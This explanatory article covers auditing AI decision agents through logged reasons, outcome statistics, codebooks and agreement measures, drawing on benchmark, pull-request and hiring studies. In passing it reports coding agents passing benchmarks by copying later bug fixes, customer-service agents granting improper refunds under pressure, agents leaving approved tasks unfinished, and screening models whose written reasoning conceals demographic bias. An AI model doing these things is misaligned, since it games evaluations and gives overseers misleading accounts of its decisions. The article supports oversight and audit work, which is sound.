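# Auditing AI decision systems with logged reasons and outcome statistics

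## What a decision agent logs and what an audit asks

A decision agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that decides individual cases under written rules. It might approve or refuse refunds, rank job applicants or take down posts. Such systems can handle more cases than a human supervisor could review individually, so anyone studying an agent's behavior has to rely largely on its logs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) uses "log" for any record generated by using an AI system, including prompts, replies, calls to outside tools, timestamps and error codes. In an audit, the operator or an outsider systematically checks these logs against what the agent ought to be doing.

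Many decision agents log a stated reason (also called a rationale) beside each decision, either as free text or as a reason code, which is an entry such as "missing receipt" from a fixed list. An auditor can read a sample of these reasons and can also count refusals, appeals, complaints and later results.

In an invented example, a shop's refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month and refuses 2,000 of them, a refusal rate of 20%. Each refusal carries one code, and the share of refusals under each code is the reason mix: 45% for a missing receipt (900), 30% for a request outside the 30-day window (600), 15% for suspected abuse (300) and 10% under "other" (200). Customers appeal 400 of the refusals and win 160 of those appeals, which is 40% of appeals and 8% of all refusals. The totals give no information about the 1,600 refusals that nobody appealed. Some of those customers presumably knew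 they had no claim, and others may have given up.

### One decision record, field by field

The decision record is the logged entry for a single case. For one of the 900 missing-receipt refusals it might look like this.

| Field | Entry (invented) | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and time | One request, 3 March, 09:12 | Ties later events to the decision |
| Input | Customer's message, order history, uploaded photo | Lets the auditor check the reason against the facts |
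| Rule version | The edition of the refund rules in force | Separates a change of rule from a change in customers |
| Model version | Exact model release and prompt | Separates a change of model from both |
| Decision | Refuse | Feeds the refusal rate |
| Stated reason | "Missing receipt": the photo shows a packing slip, without proof of payment | Gives the auditor something to read |
| Human involvement | None | Shows who actually decided |
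| Outcome | Blank at first; three weeks later, "reversed on appeal" | Feeds the appeal statistics |

These fields are rarely stored together. Model serving and rule evaluation are logged separately by different software, and appeals probably end up in a help-desk system. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, compared more than 25 existing log formats and found none that combined model output, rule evaluation, links to other systems and governance information in a single record. His own schema does, though he also chose these four layers for the comparison. It has six groups of fields: the context of the decision, the logic applied, the other systems involved, indicators of quality such as confidence, any human override, and the time. He acknowledges that for a purely learned model, the schema captures the authorisation around the model's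 output but not the model's internal reasoning.

A rule version may still be too coarse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record that names the policy clauses behind a decision, so that a policy author can trace a contested refusal to the clause responsible. If the refund rules mention receipts in four places, this record would help the auditor tell which one led to the refusal.

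The version fields help an auditor find out why outcomes changed. Suppose missing-receipt refusals rise sharply from one month to the next. With versions in the log, the auditor can split the refusals by version and see whether the rise starts when a version changes. Without them, the auditor can't tell from the refusal counts alone whether the cause was a new model, a rewritten rule or more customers leaving out receipts.

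Operators who rent a model from a provider don't fully control this field, either. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of low-cost decision models inside agents, ran 65,228 decision records through two hosted services. One provider supplied a version string but didn't promise long-term support for any version. OpenAI identified the other service, a public beta, only by a model name, so the collection date was the best available marker of what the researchers had tested. An operator in that position should log the date and time of every call as a stand-in for the version.

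### Decisions not to act

In the same study, 16 of 24 minimal requests to the version-numbered service returned server errors during one check. When a refund agent issues no refund, the customer can't tell whether its model returned an error or the agent reviewed the case and is waiting for a clearer photograph.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue for logging an agent's pauses because, without a structured trace, a justified stop and a crash look the same from outside. They say the record of a pause should include at least the time, the blocked tool, the precondition that the case failed to meet, the user's message at that moment, the recovery step the agent took, and the result of that step. A precondition can fail because information is missing, the agent cannot verify the current state, or nobody has authorised the action.

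They also measured how often agents name the missing precondition unprompted. They ran seven models with no policy on pausing through 144 simulated scenarios in personnel and software operations, and had a language model judge the results. When Llama 3.1 8B blocked a hazardous action, it named the specific missing condition 49.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding a separate software layer that checked preconditions before each tool call brought every model to 100%, but only because the layer supplies the reason. The low figure matters more to an auditor, because about half of the smaller model's stops would have left a record with nothing useful in the reason field.

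An agent can fail to act without recording a refusal. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), agents carried out none of the denied operations in 300 test episodes, a perfect score on the measure most operators would watch. But in 3,300 episodes where the user had approved the operation, they left 68 unfinished, about 2%. One agent completed an approved step and then asked for permission to take a second step, though it already had that permission. Similarly, an approved refund might never reach the customer. That case would appear among the 8,000 approvals, so an auditor who samples only refusals would miss it. Altered actions are also easy to miss, because a log of final results may not show that the agent halved a refund or passed the case to a member of staff.

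A small study suggests that logging an assistant's decisions not to act helps users understand it. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built an assistant that watches a user's screen and decides about every 15 seconds whether to offer help. Its audit panel listed selected decisions to stay silent, with reasons, and skipped repeats where nothing had changed, a sensible way to keep the log readable. Before they opened the panel, some of the 16 participants had mistaken the silence for lag. Afterwards, all 16 rated the silent entries as helpful for understanding the assistant, at 5 or more on a 7-point scale. They didn't always agree with what they read, and one answered, "Don't stay silent next time." The sessions were short and moderated and the ratings were self-reported, so the study bears on whether people can interpret a silence but leaves open whether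 the logged reasons were accurate.

### When the agent writes its reason

A stated reason can come from before the decision, from the same moment, or from some time afterwards.

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, before it decides. A reason produced with the decision is part of the same reply as the verdict, typically as a separate field in a form. The order of the two fields matters because a language model writes its output in sequence, so the reason can influence the verdict only if it comes first. A reason requested afterwards is one the model writes when an appeals clerk or an auditor asks why the agent refused a given case. The model composes this explanation from the old record, much as an outsider would, and the operator may have switched to a newer model by then. Whether any of these texts is faithful, meaning that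 it reflects what actually influenced the decision, is a separate and harder question.

An operator can log the accompanying reason and the later one in full, since both are ordinary output. The reasoning trace is mostly unavailable on commercial models. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer Claude models return an empty field by default. An operator who keeps that default pays for the reasoning but logs none of it. Adding "show all your reasoning" to the prompt is a poor workaround, because Anthropic warns that on several recent models the system may refuse requests to include the internal reasoning in the reply.

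The other large providers have similar arrangements. OpenAI's API does not expose raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request, as OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explained in June 2026. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes summaries that developers must switch on. Operators can see the full reasoning trace if they run the model themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to process this trace for the company's open-weight models, which anyone can download. So for most decision agents, the recorded reason is the one produced with the decision, perhaps accompanied by the provider's summary of the trace.

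### How much to keep

Reasons cost money to generate and store, and they can expose customers' data. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, sorts the options into four tiers in *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, part of a governance framework.

At Tier 0 the operator keeps only basic security logs, documents why it keeps so little, and relies on human oversight instead of an audit trail. FINOS recommends this for low-stakes work where a data leak would do more harm than a missing record. Tier 1 adds data sources, prompts, timestamps, tool calls, final decisions and outcomes. These are enough to reproduce a fault in a test environment and establish what happened, but not why. At Tier 2 the agent must also write out its reasoning before it calls a tool, with confidence scores and rejected alternatives where feasible. Tier 3 adds the full customer and business context,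 tamper-evident storage and real-time monitoring, and is meant for high-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems.

FINOS lists customer-facing decisions among the uses for Tier 2, so the refund agent would fall there. At Tier 1, the shop could still count refusals and appeals, but an auditor would have no written reasoning to read. FINOS also accepts that users of some models cannot fully comply with Tier 3 because the models' reasoning is hidden, and it asks those users to document the gap.

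The tiers give little detail on the format of a record, and the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, doesn't specify one. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but it is an individual's proposal and has no standing as a standard. The current version is dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027 and, as is usual for such drafts, may be cited only as "work in progress".

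Every record in the draft has twelve mandatory fields. Ten of them identify the record, session and agent; give the time and the agent's software version; describe the action's type, details and result; grade how well the agent has proved its identity; and state whether the entry dates from before, during or after the action. The other two link each record to the one before it, partly through a hash, a short code that is computed from a text and changes if anyone alters the text. A refusal must be logged before anything executes, because a refusal logged only afterwards is no evidence that the system enforced it. For deployments with verified identities, Sharif recommends that a separate component write the log, because an agent that keeps its own records could leave things out.

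The draft has some gaps for an audit of reasons. The model identifier and the reference to the governing policy are both optional, so a valid record can lack the versions an auditor needs. Reasons for denial are also optional, and the nine suggested codes concern security matters such as a revoked identity or a sanctions match. The shop would have to define its own code for "missing receipt", which the draft allows. The reasoning is optional too, and is recorded only as a hash. Sharif keeps raw inputs and outputs out of the trail to protect privacy and lets operators store them elsewhere under the same record number. An auditor needs access to that second store to read any of the text, and can then check it against the hash to confirm that nobody has edited it since.

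### Decisions, outcomes and the auditor's questions

The draft also has an "outcome" field, which records the immediate result as success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated. In an audit, it is better to reserve the word for what people later observe about a case, such as a reversal on appeal, a repaid loan or a complaint. Under Sharif's usage, a month of "outcomes" from the refund agent would include the 2,000 denials but none of the 160 reversals. Even a later outcome does not necessarily show whether the decision was correct. If a customer finds the receipt and wins the appeal, the refund was due, but the agent may have decided correctly given the information it had.

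With such records, an auditor can ask why the agent refuses certain cases. The mix of logged reasons answers this only in part, because "missing receipt" may cover both people who never had a receipt and people whose photograph the agent failed to read. The auditor can also ask whether something has changed, for example because of a new model, a broken upload form or a new trick among fraudsters. Finally, the auditor can ask whether to change an operating rule, which is any instruction, threshold or policy text that the agent applies and its operator can rewrite. For example, should the shop accept a bank statement in place of a receipt? This kind of question is the hardest to answer because it concerns refunds the shop has not yet paid under a rule it has not yet tried.

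People disagree about what the stated reasons add to an audit. Some would read them first, because they see them as the most direct evidence of why cases fail and the only evidence that distinguishes refusals with identical codes. Others would rely on outcome statistics. They argue that a model can write a plausible reason for almost any decision, whereas reversals and complaints don't depend on how the agent explains itself. A third group treats a reason mainly as a commitment. In their view, a shop that tells one customer "no receipt, no refund" has to be able to defend that reason and apply it to the next customer, whatever went on inside the model.

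## The case for reading the stated reasons

People who favor reading the reasons first argue that a count of refusals doesn't show what caused them. The refund agent's 900 missing-receipt refusals might come from customers without receipts, from an upload form that crops photographs, or from an agent that has started to reject emailed receipts that the rules allow. The shop would do nothing in the first case, repair the form in the second and rewrite the prompt in the third, but the refusal rate would be 20% in all three. Someone has to read the records to find out which cause it was.

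Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators need logs to tell apart the different behaviors and test errors that can produce the same score. They write about benchmarks, which are sets of scored test tasks, but the argument also applies to audits. Most agent benchmarks record only whether the agent passed or failed each task. An agent may pass because it is skilled or because it found a shortcut, as when coding agents copied a bug fix from a later version of the project they were supposed to repair. It may fail because it lacks the skill or because the test is broken. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of one Claude model's performance. A "fail" can also cover very different kinds of damage, including cases where customer-service agents refunded or charged more than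 double the correct amount.

### An airline test with faulty tasks

The main example is τ-Bench Airline, a test that the company Sierra built for customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks with it over several turns, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. This is close to the refund agent's job. The usual measure is pass^5, roughly the share of tasks that an agent would complete in all of five attempts. Across 13 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the average was 20.8%. Anyone who saw only that number would conclude that these agents are too unreliable to serve an airline's customers.

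The researchers used the totals to decide which logs to read. They looked for tasks with success rates under 5% and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. They used these logs to write a rubric, a step-by-step procedure for deciding whether a failed run should have counted as correct. Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric, and the researchers then checked each question by hand.

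The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's own policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a booking when the policy prohibited it. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and another eight had database or grading errors. When the researchers removed these 25 tasks, average pass^5 rose to 40.0%.

The 25 faulty tasks make up half the test, so an overall average of 20.8% and an average of 40.0% on the sound half imply about 1.6% on the faulty half. Agents almost never passed the faulty tasks reliably, as one would expect if the answer key was wrong. The finding that many tasks were faulty looks solid, because a team at Amazon had separately inspected the same 50 tasks by hand and flagged 24, of which 20 were among these 25. The 40.0% figure is less secure, because the rubric told the judges to stop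 whenever a run had not been marked as a failure. They therefore could not identify tasks that agents passed undeservedly, so the correction was likely to raise scores.

The logs also revealed a difference between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A language model searched the logs for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. A shop that counted improper refunds as an outcome would still need to read logs, because someone would have to compare each refund with the policy and the conversation.

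This is evidence for reading logs in general, and a stated reason is only one field in a log. Readers found the faults in the airline test by comparing the agents' actions with the policy, the database and the answer key, without having to trust anything the agents said. An auditor can use the refund agent's reason in the same way. "The photo shows a packing slip" is useful because the auditor can open the photo and check, whether or not the statement is faithful to the agent's actual reasoning.

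Kirgis and colleagues also accept that better test design could in theory make the reading unnecessary, but they doubt that designers can foresee everything an agent will do. Reason codes have the same weakness, since a fixed list contains only the causes its author thought of. If nobody expected the upload form to crop photographs, there is no code for it, and the affected cases end up under "missing receipt".

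A more practical objection is that nobody can read thousands of long logs, and that using a language model to read them would bring back the unreliability the reading was meant to fix. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. Their own figures only partly support this. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but flagged 35 in all, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but flagged 33. These results are good enough for listing cases to check by hand, but they would be misleading as a count, because GPT-5's flags alone would give a faulty share of 70% instead of 50%.

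### Turning free text into categories

An auditor who reads the reasons closely can establish that the upload form crops photographs. The shop also needs to know how many refusals the form accounts for, so the auditor has to sort the free-text reasons into categories and count them.

A person starts by reading a first batch of records. Dubois and colleagues note that researchers are often tempted to rush or skip this step. In their worked example, they looked for cases where an agent had refused a cybersecurity task. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few, but different models refused in different words, and some clear refusals contained none of the keywords.

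The auditor drafts a codebook, a list of categories with definitions, from the first batch. For the missing-receipt refusals, it might separate customers who sent nothing, customers who sent the wrong document, photographs that the agent could not read, and apparently valid receipts that the agent rejected. Each definition needs an example that belongs in the category and a near miss that doesn't. Dubois and colleagues also suggest an "other" category, with a short explanation, for cases nobody foresaw.

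The first draft of a codebook is rarely right. In the cybersecurity example, the researchers found during checking that some agents gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, rather than refusing or trying it, so the researchers widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include this. Changes like that can fit a codebook too closely to the cases that prompted them, so Kirgis and colleagues advise testing the final version on cases not used to refine it.

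Next, two people code the same cases without consulting each other. If they often disagree, the definitions are too vague and the resulting counts would depend on who did the coding. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but coders will agree on some cases by luck, especially when one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

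Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned categories at random but at the same rates. To get $p_e$, one multiplies the two coders' rates for each category and adds the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders sort the shop's refusals into the four existing codes, and both use the codes 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% of the time, matching the reason mix. Chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10², or 0.325. If the coders agree on 80% of cases, kappa is (0.80 − 0.325) / (1 − 0.325), or about 0.70.

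Agreement in the airline test also looks less impressive after correcting for chance. The Princeton-led team and the Amazon team gave the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, or 82%. But each team flagged about half the tasks, so they would have agreed on about half by chance, and kappa is 0.64. The Princeton-led team and GPT-5 agreed on 72% of the tasks, which gives a kappa of 0.44. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the coders are right, so two people who misread a definition in the same way will get a high score.

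Once people can apply the codebook consistently, a language model can code the rest using the same definitions and examples. Dubois and colleagues recommend that the model explain each label before giving it and quote the passage it relied on, because these models sometimes report content that isn't in the text. They also advise repeating the checks whenever the coding model changes, since another model may apply the same codebook differently.

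### The method on 14,025 explanations

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, followed most of these steps on a large scale. They adapted the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent chose either to keep waiting or to take the smaller reward and end the run. The researchers collected 84,540 runs from eight models, several of them small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In 14,025 runs the agent took the smaller reward, and the researchers saved the text it wrote just before doing so.

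Two authors independently labelled 100 randomly chosen texts and settled their disagreements by discussion. The resulting codebook had seven categories, including impulse, weighing of costs and benefits, fatigue, and the behaviour of other agents. Gemini 3.0 Flash then classified all 14,025 texts and could propose a new label when none of the seven fitted. It set aside 245 texts, fewer than 2%, as novel or ambiguous. Two authors afterwards audited 200 texts, 25 from each category and 25 from those set aside, and their labels agreed with the model's at a kappa of 0.83.

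The 0.83 figure measures agreement between people and the LLM coder, not between two people applying the codebook separately. An audit needs both measurements, because if people disagree among themselves, there is no settled standard for judging the model. The audit sample also included as many examples from rare categories as from common ones, so 0.83 can't be read directly as the accuracy of the overall counts.

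The coded texts showed a difference between two groups of agents that the outcome totals did not. Agents in one group could see what other agents had chosen and those in the other could not, but about 82% of each group held out to the end. Among the agents that gave in, those that could not see others cited fatigue in 13.4% of texts, compared with 7.7% for those that could. Agents that could see others cited the others' behaviour in 5.0% of texts. The figure for the other group was zero, as expected, since they had no one to cite.

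Timing made a larger difference. Impulse accounted for 42.6% of the texts from agents that gave in early in the run but only 16.0% of those from agents that gave in near the end, when fatigue reached 19.7%. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how people talk about waiting, or that the task made talk of fatigue more natural after many steps. They don't believe that the models were getting tired. The codebook seems to capture fairly reliably what agents write when they give in, but what caused them to give in remains an open question.

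The researchers also found no support for treating more elaborate reasons as more dependable. They measured how densely each text used words such as "because", "if" and "however". In the quarter of texts with the lowest density, 0.43% contradicted themselves by arguing both for waiting and for giving in, compared with 1.89% in the quarter with the highest density. The correlation is very weak.

### Letting a model draft the codebook

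A language model can also propose the categories. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) used one to propose categories for the reasons people gave for rejecting an AI system's suggestions. Nineteen computer science researchers used an agent that writes literature reports. Before writing each report, the agent suggested additions, such as a section on datasets, and the researchers picked the ones they wanted and explained their choices.

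A Claude model read up to 200 random examples per user, drafted categories and merged the ones that overlapped. Two authors reviewed the list and removed poor categories, and Gemini 3 Flash then assigned each explanation to one of the remaining categories. This produced 15 reasons for rejection. The most common was that the suggestion would narrow the report too much (397 cases), followed by an irrelevant topic (326), a mismatch with the user's goal (294) and a suggestion that went further than the user needed (261). Users rejected a suggestion because of the system's limitations in only 19 cases. A developer who knew only the rejection rate might have spent months making the agent better at carrying out suggestions, when users mostly objected to the suggestions themselves.

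The checking was lighter than in the marshmallow study. One author reviewed 50 of the assigned reasons and agreed with 90% of them. That figure isn't corrected for chance, and a reviewer who sees the model's answer first is probably more likely to agree with it than one who codes the case from scratch. Having a model do the drafting saves a lot of reading, but the people involved may end up knowing the categories better than the cases. An auditor who uses this method should still read a first batch personally, at least to notice what the model left out.

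### Why coders should not see the outcome

In the missing-receipt refusal of 3 March, the agent wrote that the photo showed a packing slip without proof of payment. A coder has to decide whether the customer sent the wrong document or the agent misread a valid one. If the picture is so blurred that either answer is defensible, a coder who can see that the shop reversed the refusal on appeal will be tempted to choose "agent misread it". With enough cases like this, the auditor will find that refusals in the "misread" category are often reversed, and may present this as a discovery about the agent even though the pattern arose partly because coders knew the appeal results.

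Hiding the outcomes from coders takes little work. The auditor removes the outcome column before handing over the cases and restores it by case number after coding. If the audit compares two versions of the model, the auditor should also hide which version produced each case, because a coder who expects the new one to be worse may find what they expect. Dubois and colleagues add that people who check an LLM coder should ideally not see its labels or know what result the researcher hopes for.

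In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) asked 94 women in India to rate three sunscreen concepts and explain each rating. They coded the 282 explanations for seven reasons, such as price, trust in the product's claims and how it would feel in daily use, and marked each reason as counting for the product, against it or not at all. They were unusually careful to keep the ratings from influencing the coding. They wrote the codebook without using the ratings, and the language models that did the coding were not given the ratings, the rankings or the final choices.

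The researchers took two further precautions that would suit a refund audit. They kept categories such as "intends to buy" out of the main analysis because these restate the outcome. A refund category called "not entitled to a refund" would have the same problem. They also let the coder mark a reason only if the respondent mentioned it, so the coder couldn't mark price just because the product was expensive.

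The coded reasons substantially improved predictions of how likely a respondent was to buy, beyond what her background and the product's features could predict. The coders had not seen the ratings, so the ratings can't have influenced their coding. But respondents wrote their explanations after rating the product, so some of the text may repeat the rating, and blind coding can't remove that. The reasons in this study were also written by people. When Pandey and Jajoo had language models supply reasons for simulated respondents, the reasons sounded plausible but often echoed the product description.

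Blinding can be hard to carry out. In the airline test, Kirgis and colleagues write that the LLM judges did not receive the result of each run, but the first step of the published rubric is to check whether the run was marked as a failure. A judge that knows a run failed and is looking for faulty tasks may be too ready to excuse the agent. That could be one reason both models flagged too many.

### Why agents' pull requests fail

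The most direct evidence that reasons can change the meaning of a refusal rate comes from software development. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which maintainers either merge or close without merging. AI coding agents now submit many pull requests, and people commonly judge the agents by the share that maintainers merge.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, collected 11,048 closed pull requests from five coding agents, all in open-source projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. They removed requests with no human comments, which left 9,799, of which 3,620 had been rejected. They read a sample of 717, including 353 rejections. Two people independently classified each request, with a kappa of about 0.90 on the rejections. They labeled cases that remained ambiguous "unknown".

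Of the 353 rejections, 126 (35.7%) were failures by the agent, shown by failing tests, for example, or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) had workflow causes: the request was a duplicate, had been replaced by another, had gone inactive, or was only a test. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason, often because someone had closed the request without comment.

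These are mostly human reviewers' reasons, which the coders recovered from comments, test results and the way each request was closed. Like the shop's customers, the AI agents in this study are subject to the decisions, most of which people make. The study therefore provides evidence about what reasons add to a rejection rate, but not about the quality of the reasons an AI system logs for its own decisions.

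Peralta and colleagues' counts don't quite establish their conclusion that agent failures were not the main driver of rejection. Agent failures would account for 35.7% of rejections if none of the unknown cases were agent failures and 68.8% if all of them were, so they may or may not be the majority. The rejection rate overstates visible agent error, since nearly a third of rejections had a different, identifiable cause.

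The reasons matter most in a comparison of two agents, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. The counts in this table come from Peralta and colleagues, and the last two rows are calculated from those counts.

| | Devin | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed by people | 3,380 | 3,989 |
| Rejected | 1,567 (46.4%) | 1,155 (29.0%) |
| Rejections read | 153 | 113 |
| Agent failure | 37 (24.2%) | 54 (47.8%) |
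| Workflow cause | 69 (45.1%) | 19 (16.8%) |
| No visible reason | 47 (30.7%) | 40 (35.4%) |
| Observable agent failures as a share of all requests (arithmetic) | 11.2% | 13.8% |
| The same, if every unknown case was an agent failure (arithmetic) | 25.5% | 24.1% |

Devin looks much worse than Codex by rejection rate, at 46.4% to 29.0%. Multiplying each rate by the share of rejections that were agent failures gives an estimate of how often each agent visibly failed. That share was 24.2% for Devin and 47.8% for Codex, so Devin visibly failed on 11.2% of all its requests and Codex on 13.8%, which makes Codex look slightly worse. If every unknown case was also an agent failure, Devin looks worse again, at 25.5% to 24.1%.

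Chance could easily account for either of these small gaps, which are 2.6 points one way and 1.4 points the other. The estimates rest on 153 and 113 rejections, and if those are treated as random samples, each estimate has a 95% margin of error of between two and four points. The unknown cases may also differ between the agents, which could open a wide gap in either direction. The reasons therefore don't support the ranking by rejection rate or any other ranking of the agents.

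If the unknown cases divide between agent failures and workflow causes in the same way as the cases with a visible reason, they can be left out. The failure rates are then about 16% for Devin and 21% for Codex, a clear win for Devin. But the records don't show whether the unknown cases divide this way, and maintainers may explain themselves more often in some situations than in others.

Approvals can be misleading too, because a merge rate counts requests that reviewers corrected or sent back for changes the same as those they accepted as submitted. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged requests and found that in 56 of them (15.4%), a reviewer had asked for changes or made corrections before merging. The figure for GitHub's Copilot was 29 of 49.

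### What counts as a visible reason

Part of Devin's high rejection rate seems to come from a product feature. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read 654 rejected requests from the same underlying dataset, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from human developers. They attributed 32.1% of Devin's rejections to inactivity, a much higher share than for the other agents. Devin can close its own requests automatically when nobody responds, and in one case it did so after seven days. The totals then count the request as rejected even if no maintainer looked at the code. This is obvious from the closing comments but can't be worked out from the rejection rate.

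The biggest problem with relying on stated reasons is that they are often missing. In the same study, Nakashima and colleagues found no stated reason for 67.9% of the rejections, about twice the share that Peralta and colleagues classed as unknown. Peralta and colleagues had already removed requests without human comments and accepted failed tests as evidence of a reason, while Nakashima and colleagues kept requests without comments and relied on the review discussion. An audit that reports "no reason given" should therefore say where its coders looked. Rejection rates also depend on how requests are selected. Codex's rate was about 14% in the broader set of projects used by Nakashima and colleagues, half of what it was in the other study.

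Two-thirds of the cases have no stated reason, which leaves few for comparing reasons. Nakashima and colleagues report seven categories of reason that occurred only among the agents' requests, including requests that were too large to review and distrust of AI-written code. Most of these categories are tiny. Size accounted for 1.5% of the agents' rejections, about eight cases, and distrust of AI-written code accounted for one. Even if human developers' requests were rejected for their size just as often, a sample of 109 would contain no such case about one time in five. The researchers acknowledge that their samples may be too small for strong claims about these differences.

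They also offer rules for filtering out silent requests before anyone reads them, such as dropping those that the author closed within a week. This saves time for someone who wants to learn what kinds of reasons exist, but it would be a mistake before estimating how common each reason is, because it removes cases whose causes nobody knows.

The refund shop is in a better position, since its agent has to enter a reason for every refusal. The closest it comes to a missing reason is the 200 refusals a month coded "other", a label that explains almost nothing. If the agent also logs a sentence of free text, those are probably the records to read first.

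## The case for relying on outcome statistics

A customer who is wrongly denied a refund loses the same amount of money whatever reason the agent logged. People who favor outcome statistics therefore judge a decision agent by whom it refuses, how often, and how those cases turn out. They discount the stated reason because a model could supply one for either verdict.

Supporters of outcome statistics also argue that checking a reason against the facts is not enough. Suppose an agent writes that it turned a customer down because the photo showed a packing slip, and the auditor confirms this from the photo. The agent may still have accepted packing slips from other customers all month. The reason would then be true without explaining why this customer was turned down, and only a comparison across customers would reveal the difference in treatment.

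### A hiring test in which the reasons gave nothing away

The main evidence for this view is a study of language models that screen job applicants, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology and gave each one to the models more than once, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest the applicant's race (Black or White) and gender. Each time, the model decided whether to offer an interview. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open-weight models from the Mistral and Gemma families. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages over the four.

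In a simple prompt, these instructions seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were small. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favoring Black over White applicants and female over male ones. Mistral's racial gap, for example, rose from 2 points to 11.

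Adding Meta's company description to the prompt produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the three commercial models answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, but a gap returned when the prompt also instructed them to be highly selective.

The researchers then searched the reasoning that accompanied the biased decisions for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning traces in a setting where it invited Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés when only the demographic details changed, and none of the traces acknowledged those details.

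In one of these cases, the model invited "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. Both times it noted a military background and a format that could be more polished. It wrote that Williams's skills would transfer to a technology company, but that Baker's background might keep him out of the top tier. An auditor who had only Baker's record would probably find nothing wrong when comparing it with the résumé.

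Deleting names wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. In another test, Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymized résumés, listing membership in a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory), and the models favored applicants from the historically Black colleges. The researchers acknowledge that the colleges may also differ in prestige. Their best evidence that race was responsible comes from changing the models' internal activity. Using unrelated examples, they found a pattern of activity that distinguished Black from White applicants. When they set it to a neutral value while the models read the résumés, the gap between the colleges shrank to a low level.

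According to the abstract, bias from cues like college affiliation was invisible in the models' reasoning. But the paper's college results are for open-weight models, while the reasoning it searched came from commercial models evaluating applicants who differed in name and pronouns. The evidence that bias doesn't show in the reasoning is therefore stronger for names than for colleges.

### Comparing refusal rates between groups

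Karvonen and Marks could choose each applicant's apparent race, but an auditor with a log of real cases has to start with the existing groups, usually by comparing how often the agent refuses each one.

American regulators have a rule of thumb for this, the four-fifths rule. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) explains that there is initial evidence of adverse impact if a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the majority group's. The employer then has to show that the selection method relates to the job. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted about 39% of applicants in the setting where its decisions flipped. If the two groups' rates were equally far from that average, at roughly 44% and 34%, their ratio was 0.77 and the model would have failed the test.

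The rule is much more lenient when most cases succeed. If the refund agent approved 85% of requests from one group of customers and 70% from another, the ratio would be 0.82, which passes. But the agent would refuse the second group twice as often, so an auditor should compare refusal rates as well as approval rates.

### Comparing cases of equal risk

A gap can also have an innocent explanation. Customers who shop by phone might be refused more often because more of them send requests after the 30-day window. The auditor needs to compare customers whose cases are about equally strong.

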